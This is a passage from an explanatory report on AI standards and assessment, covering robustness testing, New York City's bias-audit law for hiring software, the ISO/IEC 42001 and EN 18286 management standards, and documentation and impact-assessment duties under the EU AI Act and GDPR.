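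This analysis supports only part of the claim that testing is immature. Recall and precision have well-established formulas that any competent laboratory can apply. But there is no agreement on which errors matter most in each use, and more research on testing will not produce it. A health authority could settle this for melanoma software now by setting a minimum recall and a maximum number of false alarms.

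### Robust against what?

Methods for testing robustness are less settled. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the word "robustness" means little until a developer specifies which aspect of performance should stay stable, and under which disturbances. The answers depend on the system's purpose, data and model type.

To illustrate this, they compared two published studies of software that detects disease in medical images. Both systems used the same broad type of neural network, and both teams measured how well the software separated sick from healthy cases before and after a disturbance, but the disturbances they tested had little in common.

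| | Kidney cancer in tissue images | Tuberculosis in chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Somebody manipulates the images to deceive the software | Patients differ from those in the training data |
| Test | Six types of attack, each at three strengths | Training on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then testing on American ones |
| Extra measure | How often the attacks succeeded | None |

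Both tests are reasonable, but neither could replace the other. A hospital in Chicago that wants to use the tuberculosis software needs to know whether it works on local patients, and the hospital would learn very little about that from a test of resistance to six kinds of attack. If a standard allowed either test, a company could choose the easier one and call its product robust.

Tamponi and colleagues therefore doubt that general standards are enough on their own. They note that the Commission requested, at a minimum, a range of technical options with guidance on when to use each. They propose that general standards define shared principles and terms, while standards for each field list the relevant disturbances and suitable tests. A public repository of methods would keep the advice current, because benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

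They predicted, before the December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, that the standard was unlikely to provide enough detail for different contexts. The draft largely confirms this. It contains many methods and examples but lets the company choose the disturbances and thresholds, and it covers only neural networks. It would also have difficulty meeting the Commission's criterion that a harmonised standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices".

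Two studies chosen as illustrations can't show how often tests differ this much, but they do show that a single robustness test for all medical imaging would be a bad idea. A committee might still be able to write a good test for tuberculosis software, and Tamponi and colleagues believe it could.

### A team that certified its own system

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) applied an existing assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to a real system. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six subjects: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The researchers had time to cover only reliability and fairness.

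The system was part of an art installation called RIOT. A webcam films a visitor's face, software classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film on screen changes in response. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so the researchers rebuilt it and started from the rebuilt version.

That version classified 53.88% of the validation images correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. Further tests showed that the software's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, a weakness the accuracy figure had hidden. Its confidence would have been 25% if it had considered all four emotions equally likely. The training data contained no information on age, sex or race, so the team could not check whether the software worked equally well across these groups.

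The researchers added images and demographic labels, built a much larger network and trained it to handle poor light and partly covered faces. The new version reached 68.19% accuracy, above the 60% minimum, and its confidence rose to 78.7%. The researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

The catalogue helped as a development tool because it led the team to look for problems and fix them, but it was a much weaker basis for a verdict. The system passed even though its accuracy was 45.61% for people over 70 and 54.89% for blurred images, both below the 60% minimum. The researchers reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience and that its operators could prevent blur. These reasons are sensible for an art installation, and the researchers say that other uses would first require a solution for older people. But another assessor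 could have failed the system on the same numbers.

The confidence figure illustrates how a standard might lock in a poor test. The researchers treated the rise in confidence from 27% to 78.7% as an improvement. But if 78.7% is the average over the test images, the software is now overconfident, because it is right only 68.19% of the time. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 also mentions low uncertainty in a model's outputs as a sign of robustness. A committee that turned this into a pass mark would reward software for high confidence, whether or not its outputs were correct.

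The study has limits as evidence. The researchers tested the old and new versions on different sets of images, so the two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. They acknowledge that they also built the system, applied the criteria and judged the result themselves. Their verdict has no legal effect, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

### The reply: measure consistently now, set limits by sector later

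Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, accept much of this criticism, including that the same model can give different answers to the same question, that small changes in data can cause large drops in performance, and that many benchmarks reward superficial pattern matching. They still think standards are necessary, because without them every provider would invent its own proof and every assessor would have to judge it from scratch.

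Their main proposal is to redefine "reproducible" so that the properties a laboratory measures must stay within a stated range, but the outputs need not be identical every time. A company might run its melanoma software 20 times with different random settings and report that recall was between 88% and 91%. If an independent laboratory then measured 80% on the same data, either the company's claim or one of the tests would be wrong. To make such checks possible, a standard could require companies to supply a ready-made test environment and publish the uncertainty of each result.

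These measurements would be part of a wider risk management process. The provider lists what could go wrong, assigns a control to each hazard and tests that the control works. If nobody knows what limit is safe, the provider can release the system in stages and watch for early signs of harm. The provider also decides in advance which changes to the model require a new evaluation.

General standards would define these methods, and sector standards would set the limits. A clinical standard, for example, could require a minimum recall at a stated disease frequency and a check that the software's confidence is justified for each demographic group. These requirements would remove most of the freedom in the melanoma example and would have caught the emotion software's overconfidence.

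The proposal is persuasive as a way to make results comparable, which is necessary before anyone can set a sensible limit. But results can be consistent and still useless, since the product that never flags anybody would score 99.5% accuracy in every laboratory that tested it on the same photographs. Until the sector standards exist, a provider could follow the general method and still choose a flattering measure. The planned European accuracy standard will probably not prevent this, because it is "not specific to any particular sector", according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. To write sector standards, the committees would also have to return to the question of who should decide how much error people must accept.

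Bisconti and Galisai propose a plan similar to that of Tamponi and colleagues, with specialised standards beneath a general one. They differ mainly over how much the general standard is worth on its own. Bisconti and Galisai see it as a framework that can already produce useful evidence, whereas Tamponi and colleagues fear it will encourage superficial compliance.

### How independent laboratories could settle it

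Bisconti and Galisai write that independent laboratories should be able to carry out a standard test "with similar outcomes". Researchers could check whether a draft standard meets this requirement by giving it to, say, ten laboratories with the same melanoma software and forbidding them to consult one another. They would need to repeat the trial with several systems, because agreement on one easy case would prove little.

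In a first round, all the laboratories would use the same photographs and measures. If their results differed widely, the method would be too immature to standardise, as the critics claim. In a second round, each laboratory would choose its own photographs, measures, disturbances and pass marks, as far as the draft allowed. If results matched in the first round but diverged in the second, the measurements would be sound but the draft would leave too much open, which a sector standard could fix.

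The organisers should also include software with a known fault, such as poor recall on dark skin, because ten laboratories could agree and still all miss the fault.

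## Do shared standards prevent fragmented assessments?

Supporters of shared standards expect them to make AI assessments consistent. If they are right, a company should face similar requirements in every market, two auditors should reach the same verdict on the same system, and nobody should have to pay twice for the same audit.

The company that sells CV-ranking software could face all of these problems. The EU requires it to manage risks to applicants' rights, while New York City requires its customers to publish a ratio of selection rates, so the criteria differ between jurisdictions. Two New York auditors might use different records and calculate different ratios, so methods can differ even under a single rule. A bank, a hospital and an airline might each send a team to audit the same version of the software, so the company would be audited repeatedly.

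Standards bodies offer a separate remedy for each problem. Common terms and requirements should make the criteria more alike. If two countries define bias in the same way, evidence collected for one is at least relevant to the other. Common methods should make auditors more consistent by fixing which data they use, how they calculate results and how they handle gaps. Mutual recognition between accreditation bodies should prevent repeat assessments, so that a certificate from Spain can satisfy a buyer in Japan.

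Mutual recognition depends on the other two remedies. The Spanish certificate does not help the Japanese buyer if it covers a standard the buyer doesn't ask for, or if the buyer suspects Spanish auditors of being lenient. Recognition agreements also bind only the accreditation bodies. Customers can still insist on their own audit, and a law can require a particular kind of assessor. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a body outside the EU may do the work of a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU. An American certifier's accreditation does not give it that right, no matter how many accreditation bodies recognise it.

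### A fixed formula without an auditing standard

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a law prescribes a measurement without an agreed way to audit it. It was the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its implementing rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. Employers that use such software to screen candidates must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

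One public commenter wanted the city to regulate the auditors as well, but the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) regulates only their independence. An auditor may not have helped to develop or use the software, and may not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rule requires no qualifications. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that it also leaves the auditor, or a standards body, to decide how to access the software, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. No standards body had filled the gap, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Working it out* found no consistent practices for algorithm auditors to follow.

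The rule defines the arithmetic much more precisely. A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its "impact ratio" is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

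Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

### How the data change the ratio

In the city's other example, software that screens CVs selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. But the calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race the employer does not know. If 50 of them were Black and the software selected 10 of those 50, the selection rate for Black applicants would fall to 180 of 440 (40.9%) and their impact ratio to 0.79.

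The result also depends on which group the auditor uses for comparison. Suppose the software selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 if the auditor compares them with the small group and 0.84 if the auditor excludes that group and compares them with white applicants. The rule lets auditors leave a category out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but does not specify whether such a category can still serve as the comparison.

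This 2% exemption has a reasonable purpose. In the CV example, the software selected 7 of 17 Native American and Alaska Native women, the only group with a ratio below 0.8. One more selection would have raised their ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. An auditor could omit the ratio but would have to explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. However, the exemption makes the smallest groups the most likely to be missing from the results.

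Employers can also rely on data pooled from several employers. An employer whose software selects 50% of 200 men and 30% of 200 women has a ratio of 0.60. If the vendor adds records from other employers, where the software selected 50% of 1,800 men and 49% of 1,800 women, the ratio rises to 0.94. The first employer may publish the pooled figure if it contributed its own records.

For software that gives scores, the rule compares how many people in each group score above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Every auditor who followed the rule would still report 1.00, so a shared method can also lead auditors to agree on a number that doesn't reflect the disparity.

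### What researchers found in New York

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits as if they were applying for jobs, about five months after the law took effect. The students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, a situation they call "null compliance". The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider who finds no audit on its website cannot check that decision.

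Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023 and found little agreement on what an auditor does. Some prepared companies for an audit, others carried out the audit, advised on how to reduce bias, or certified that another firm had done the audit properly. Several thought they could advise a client and still be independent, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Sometimes another department of the employer carried out the early audits.

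Auditors also had to find their own criteria. One organisation in the interviews used ISAE 3000, a general international standard for assurance work, and draft criteria from another participant. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, derives its own criteria for the law.

The choice of data gave auditors even more freedom. One told Groves and colleagues that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the US population is. These interviews show what kinds of disagreement exist but not how common they are, because only 16 people took part and some who had published audits declined.

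*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on frequency. The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 by 11 auditors. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1. The city's formula makes this impossible, because no group can have a higher rate than the most-selected group. The main cause was that auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, even though the rule seemed to have settled this.

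Missing data made many of the results uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Where an audit reported how many such applicants there were, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question and the software had rejected them all. Under this assumption, which the researchers accept is unlikely, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

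Test data also caused problems. The rule allows it when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Some auditors produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator, so those scores provide no information about how the software treats real people.

The two studies of published audits use different ways of counting ratios below 0.8, which suggest discrimination. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These results are compatible because one audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20, and each has an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be. An employer could choose whichever way of counting looks better.

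In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City enforced its AI hiring law. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls went to the wrong place. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Even public officials checking compliance with the same law reached very different results.

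An auditing standard could have prevented some of this. It could have defined the comparison group and set rules for drawing samples and reporting missing data. It could also have settled the dispute over advice, as ISO/IEC 17021-1 already does for bodies that certify management systems. But it would not have made employers admit that the law covers their software, or made the city check more carefully. In New York, a formula alone did not produce consistent audits. No similar city had both the law and an auditing standard, so nobody can say how much a standard would have helped.

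### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17

Companies can also face fragmented assessments because standards bodies publish different standards for similar tasks. ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both cover how a company manages its AI, but only EN 18286 has a legal role under the AI Act. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system.

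ISO defines risk in relation to an organisation's objectives and includes good effects as well as bad ones. In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, where harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights.

Suppose the CV company could release a new version before it finishes testing the software on older applicants. It expects the early release to bring in €2 million and complaints to cost €200,000. Under ISO's concept of risk, a manager could record this as a risk worth taking. Under the European concept, the €2 million is irrelevant, and the manager has to estimate how many older applicants the software would wrongly reject, how badly this would affect them and whether anyone could put it right.

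In practice the gap is narrower than the definitions suggest. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a separate assessment of how AI affects people, so the company could not ignore the older applicants. The draft of EN 18286 also keeps a concept close to ISO's in one place, its planning clause, which covers the risk that the management system itself will fail. A note distinguishes this from risk management for the AI system.

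The difference in purpose matters more in practice. A company uses ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue its own objectives responsibly and EN 18286 to make sure its AI systems comply with the law. If the CV company sets a loose limit on bias and meets it, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may have no reason to object, but EN 18286 requires the company to derive its quality objectives from legal requirements.

The table compares the two documents and lists evidence that a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could probably reuse.

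| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, enquiry draft | Reusable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems | Records of who is responsible for what |
| Scope | An organisation or part of one | A defined set of AI systems | An inventory of systems, if the company has one |
| Risk | Effect on the organisation's objectives | Probability and severity of harm | The harms found in impact assessments, but not the risk ratings |
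| Objectives | The company chooses them | They must serve legal compliance | Monitoring data |
| Choice of measures | A statement of applicability justifies each control | The company records how it meets each essential requirement | Test reports that address the same requirement |
| Staff and documents | Competence and document control | Similar, but staff must also understand the relevant law | Most training records and document procedures |
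| Authorities | The company decides what to communicate | Set procedures for contact with authorities and for serious incidents | Complaint and incident records |

A certified company would therefore already have much of the paperwork. The drafters adapted several passages from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on management's duties, the quality policy, objectives and channels for reporting concerns. But ISO/IEC 42001 has no counterpart to the strategy for regulatory compliance, so the company would have to write that from scratch. It would also have to show the underlying records, because a certificate proves only that an auditor examined a sample of them against a different standard.

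Auditors who work with EN 18286 may run into the same problem as those in New York. ISO/IEC 42006 contains rules for auditing against ISO/IEC 42001, but according to Portail Qualité, JTC 21 was still working on its own conformity assessment framework, prEN 18285, in July 2026. Until that framework is ready, these auditors have common criteria but no European standard on how to assess AI against them.

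The two standards differ mainly because they serve different aims. If JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, companies would have had one document to follow, but it would not have met the AI Act's requirements, and an authority would have had to ask for the missing evidence separately. A shared standard can remove accidental differences between two sets of rules, such as different names for the same test, but not differences that legislators intended.

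### What a mapping between frameworks proves

Governments and standards bodies try to bridge these gaps with "crosswalks", tables that match the parts of one framework with those of another. For example, NIST's website offers a crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework, one of the best-known frameworks. The NIST framework groups AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST does not certify the companies that use it.

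Singapore's government launched its own framework, AI Verify, in 2022. To use it, a company answers questions about its processes and runs software that tests its model for fairness, robustness and explainability. Singapore and NIST published a crosswalk between their frameworks in October 2023, and another crosswalk links AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001.

These tables save time. If the CV company has already tested its software for fairness with AI Verify, it can look up which part of ISO/IEC 42001 the results are relevant to. But a match shows only that both frameworks cover the same subject. One may be stricter than the other or require different evidence. Under NIST's framework, an organisation evaluates fairness and documents the results. AI Verify's software calculates differences between groups, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company set its own objectives. So a company could have a document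 for every matching entry even if its software wrongly rejects twice as many women as men.

For example, an annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clause on product realisation, which covers managing harm to people, with ISO/IEC 42001's clause on operation, which covers that standard's risk assessments. Yet the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the two concepts of risk are so different. Someone who read only the annex might conclude that one risk assessment would satisfy both standards.

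Gaps can also add up when a company uses several crosswalks in a row. Suppose three frameworks have ten requirements each. Eight requirements in the first match eight in the second, and eight in the second match eight in the third. Only six of the first framework's requirements are certain to have a match in the third, even if every match is perfect.

### China's standards

China takes part in SC 42 and has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, GB/T 45081, so a Chinese company and a German one can work from the same text on AI management. China has also written its own standards for generative AI. One of these, GB 45438, has been mandatory since September 2025 and specifies how companies must label AI-generated content.

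China's basic security requirements for generative AI services, first issued in 2024, set the kind of pass marks that the ISO and IEC documents leave out. A service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. But the prohibited content includes violations of "core socialist values". A European laboratory could repeat the test exactly and still have little use for the result, because European law does not prohibit the same content. Chinese and European assessors could share a method for counting refusals, but they would need different test questions.

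### Measuring agreement between auditors

Researchers could test whether a standard makes auditors more consistent by giving 20 audit teams the same applicant records and company files. Ten teams would use only the text of the law, and the other ten would also use an auditing standard. If the standard works, the teams using it should agree with one another much more often than the teams without it.

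The researchers would have to allow for agreement by chance. If auditors pass 90% of companies, two who decided at random at that rate would still agree 82% of the time, because both would pass a company 81% of the time and both would fail it 1% of the time. Observed agreement of 90% would therefore be less than half of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and 98% would be almost 90% of the way.

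New York could run a cheaper test by adopting a standard that defines the comparison group. Researchers could then collect the published audits again and count those with an impact ratio above 1. The share should drop from 54% to almost zero. If it stayed high, auditors would be misreading or ignoring the standard, and more detailed standards would probably not help.

To test whether shared standards reduce repeated auditing, researchers could follow companies that hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as they seek an assessment against EN 18286, and record how many days the auditors spend and which documents they accept without rechecking. If certified companies need nearly as much auditor time as similar companies without a certificate, the overlap between the two standards has little practical value.

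## What standards add to documentation and impact-assessment duties

Auditors of AI systems rely mostly on the company's own records, some of which EU law requires. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation, and some deployers, the organisations that use such systems, must assess how their use affects people's rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a further assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Standards can help companies write these documents well, but the ten subjects on which the European Commission requested standards include neither technical documentation nor impact assessment.

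### Who writes each document and who can read it

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the duties as they have stood since July 2026. The duties apply to CV-ranking software from December 2027. The last row of the table comes from the GDPR.

| Document | Who writes it | When | How long it must exist | Who can read it |
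|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | The provider | Before the system goes on the market, with updates afterwards | 10 years | Authorities that give a reason, and a notified body if one takes part |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system, automatically | During use | At least six months | Authorities that give a reason |
| EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) | The provider | After the conformity assessment | 10 years | Authorities, importers, distributors and usually the public |
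| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Certain deployers | Before first use, with updates when the facts change | No fixed period | The market surveillance authority; the public sees a summary if the deployer is a public body |
| Data protection impact assessment (GDPR Article 35) | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data | Before the risky use begins | No fixed period | The data-protection authority |

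The difference between the ten-year and six-month retention periods could matter in a dispute. Suppose the CV software rejects an applicant in January, and she learns in September that other people with career breaks were rejected too. The provider must still have the technical documentation, but the employer may already have deleted the log that shows how the software ranked her. Six months is only the minimum, and the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose. A standard on logging could tie the period to the time applicants have to bring a discrimination claim.

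The applicant cannot demand the technical documentation herself. The employer has to tell her that it uses the software, and she can look the product up in the EU's public database, which includes the declaration and the instructions for use. An equality body can get more, but since the 2026 amendment it has to ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer "without undue delay". EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital-rights groups, counts this access among the safeguards that the amendment weakened or complicated. According to the preamble, however, equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask a company directly.

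### What the technical documentation must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces the Act's nine-point list of minimum contents for technical documentation. The provider describes the system in general, including its version and the hardware it runs on. It also explains how it built the system: the design choices, the origin and selection of the training data, labelling, human oversight, cybersecurity and tests. The responsible staff must date and sign every test report. The remaining points cover the system's limits, the choice of performance measures, risk management, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

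Some of these items would answer questions that critics of standards committees have raised. The provider must record any trade-offs it made between technical solutions. If the CV company decided against retuning its software because equal error rates for men and women would have meant 18 more wrongful rejections, it must record that decision. The provider must also state how accurate the system is for the particular groups on which customers will use it, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. A company that reports 99% accuracy for a product that never finds the rare cases would have to justify that measure in writing.

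Smaller firms can provide all this "in a simplified manner". The original Act allowed this for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. In 2026 the European Union extended the option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750, subject to financial limits. The Commission must provide a form for simplified documentation, but the amendment sets no deadline for it. Firms that take the option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The amendment leaves Annex IV unchanged, so smaller firms still have to cover the same nine points as larger ones, only more briefly.

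The Commission expected the extension to save small mid-caps €2.5 million a year, less than 1% of the maximum savings it predicted from its whole proposal, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). The €2.5 million also includes gentler treatment in penalties. Small firms that answered the Commission's consultation mainly wanted tools and guidance, which suggests that they worry less about the length of the file than about knowing what to put in it. A standard could help them if it described a test they could copy.

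### What a list of standards replaces

Point 7 of Annex IV requires the provider to list in the file the cited harmonised standards it has applied, in full or in part. If it has applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements in Section 2 of the Act and list any other relevant standards it used.

Suppose the Commission had cited a standard for finding bias in training data. A CV company that followed it could name the standard and the clauses instead of describing its method in full, which would leave the authority much less to read. A competitor with its own method would have to describe how it drew its sample, which groups it compared, how it handled missing data and why all this satisfies Article 10. That description might run to thirty pages, and the authority would have to judge a method it had never seen.

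Both companies still have to run the test and report the numbers. They also have to describe their training data, because a standard can specify how to count CVs with career breaks but not how many the data contains. They must explain why their performance measures suit the product, even if a standard recommends those measures for products of this kind. A citation under point 7 therefore replaces an explanation of method, but the company must still provide the evidence.

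A provider would be unwise to rely on EN 18286, the quality management standard, to avoid describing how it meets the rules on data or accuracy. Point 7 requires the detailed description only where the provider has applied no harmonised standards. EN 18286 is now a cited harmonised standard, so applying it arguably removes the requirement under point 7. But Article 11 separately requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system meets all of Section 2, and Article 17 requires the provider to set out how it will meet any requirement that the standards do not cover.

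ISO and IEC documents belong among the "other relevant standards". If the CV company writes that it calculated recall according to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a reader knows the formula, but the authority doesn't have to presume that the system complies with the Act. Under Article 42, a provider can benefit from a presumption even without a standard. If it trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting in which people use it, authorities must presume that the system meets Article 10(4), which concerns that setting. The CV company could claim this presumption by showing that its data come from the countries and types of job for which its customers recruit.

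### ISO/IEC 42005, step by step

Technical documentation describes a product, whereas an impact assessment examines how its use affects people. ISO and IEC published guidance on such assessments, ISO/IEC 42005, in May 2025. The guidance is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company against it. ISO/IEC 42001, however, requires an impact assessment. Audit Workshop's *AI System Impact Assessment* (2026), a guide from a training firm, distinguishes this from the risk assessment in the same standard.

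A city council that wants to rank job applicants with the CV software could follow the guidance like this:

1. The council writes down its procedure. It decides who carries out assessments, at what stage, and how they fit with the risk and privacy assessments it already does.
2. It sets thresholds. Some uses may need approval from senior management, and the council may rule out others altogether. It also chooses a scale for rating impacts.
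3. It describes the software, its purpose and its intended uses. It adds unintended uses that it can foresee, such as a manager who runs the CVs of existing staff through the software to choose whom to dismiss.
4. It records what it knows about the data and the model, mostly from the provider.
5. It describes where and in which languages people will use the software. A model trained on German CVs may rank a Turkish applicant's CV badly because it does not recognise the schools.
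6. It identifies the people affected, including applicants, recruiters and people who may not apply at all if they know that software will read their CVs.
7. It lists the benefits and harms for each group, including what happens if the software fails or somebody misuses it.
8. It chooses measures to reduce the harms, records the results and has somebody with the authority to stop the project approve them.
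9. It monitors the software in use and repeats the assessment when something important changes.

The sixth and seventh steps are the most useful because they make the council consider people who are not its customers. The second step is the weakest because the guidance, like most ISO and IEC documents on AI, lets the organisation set the thresholds, and a council in a hurry can set them high enough to avoid a full assessment.

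### How the guidance compares with the two legal duties

| | ISO/IEC 42005 | AI Act, Article 27 | GDPR, Article 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should or must assess | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance | Whoever decides why and how to use the personal data |
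| Trigger | The organisation's own thresholds | First use of a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure | A likely high risk to people |
| Affected people | Individuals, groups and society | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected | Individuals |
| Subject | Benefits and harms of many kinds | Risks of harm, with a view to all fundamental rights | Risks to rights and freedoms from the use of personal data, and whether that use is necessary and proportionate |
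| Consultation | Recommended | The article does not require it | The views of the people concerned, "where appropriate" |
| Notification | The organisation decides | Results go to the market surveillance authority | The data-protection authority, if a high risk would remain |

Article 27 covers fewer organisations than its title suggests. A bank must carry out a rights assessment before it uses AI to score loan applicants. An ordinary private bank does not need one to rank job applicants with the CV software, but the city council does. Both need a data protection impact assessment, because the software automatically evaluates applicants in a way that can keep them from getting a job. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises this "limited scope" and the article's minimal procedural safeguards.

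The council must describe how and for what process it will use the software, for how long, and how often. It must also describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how staff will oversee the software, and what the council will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. It can rely on an earlier assessment in a similar case, or on one the provider carried out. If its data protection impact assessment already covers a point, it can refer to the relevant pages or copy them in.

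Following ISO/IEC 42005 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act or the GDPR. The Commission has not cited it, and the presumption in Article 40 of the Act covers Section 2, while Article 27 is in Section 3. The GDPR gives some weight to approved codes of conduct, but ISO/IEC 42005 is not one. A council that followed the guidance would have done much of the thinking that Article 27 requires, but would still have to show that it had covered all six points.

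It would also have to move its findings into another format. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire for Article 27, with comments open until 15 January 2027. The draft follows the article's six points and was developed with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version and send it to the market surveillance authority. The questionnaire will probably influence how public bodies assess AI more than any standard will, because they must use it.

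Voluntary guidance can add most on consultation. Article 27 lets the council finish its assessment without consulting any applicants. The GDPR asks for people's views only "where appropriate", which leaves the council considerable discretion. ISO/IEC 42005 also recommends consultation, but following it is voluntary. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights mainly for public authorities, offers the council a five-phase alternative that starts from human rights standards.

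None of the three texts in the table specifies how to rate harm to a right. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), by Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, sets out the elements of a model template. His later advice for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), covers the method and the role of participation. Researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without using numbers or averaging across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

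The ban on averaging stops low scores from hiding a serious risk. Suppose the council gave the CV software 4 out of 4 for the risk of discrimination and 1 each for privacy, freedom of expression and access to documents. The average would be 1.75, which looks harmless even though the software may be excluding mothers from jobs. The advice carries a notice that it is not official EU guidance, although Rijo's headline calls the method the Commission's. Councils can therefore use another scale unless the final questionnaire prescribes one.

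### Legal credit in Texas and Colorado

Two American states have tied legal protection to voluntary frameworks more loosely than the EU does. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids certain uses of AI, including using it with intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework. ISO/IEC 42001 would presumably qualify. The law does not require a certificate, so the company could use its own records as evidence of compliance.

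The Texas defence would rarely matter to the CV company. If its software marks down career breaks by accident, the company has not intended to discriminate, so it has probably not broken this law. The defence does not cover other discrimination laws, which still apply.

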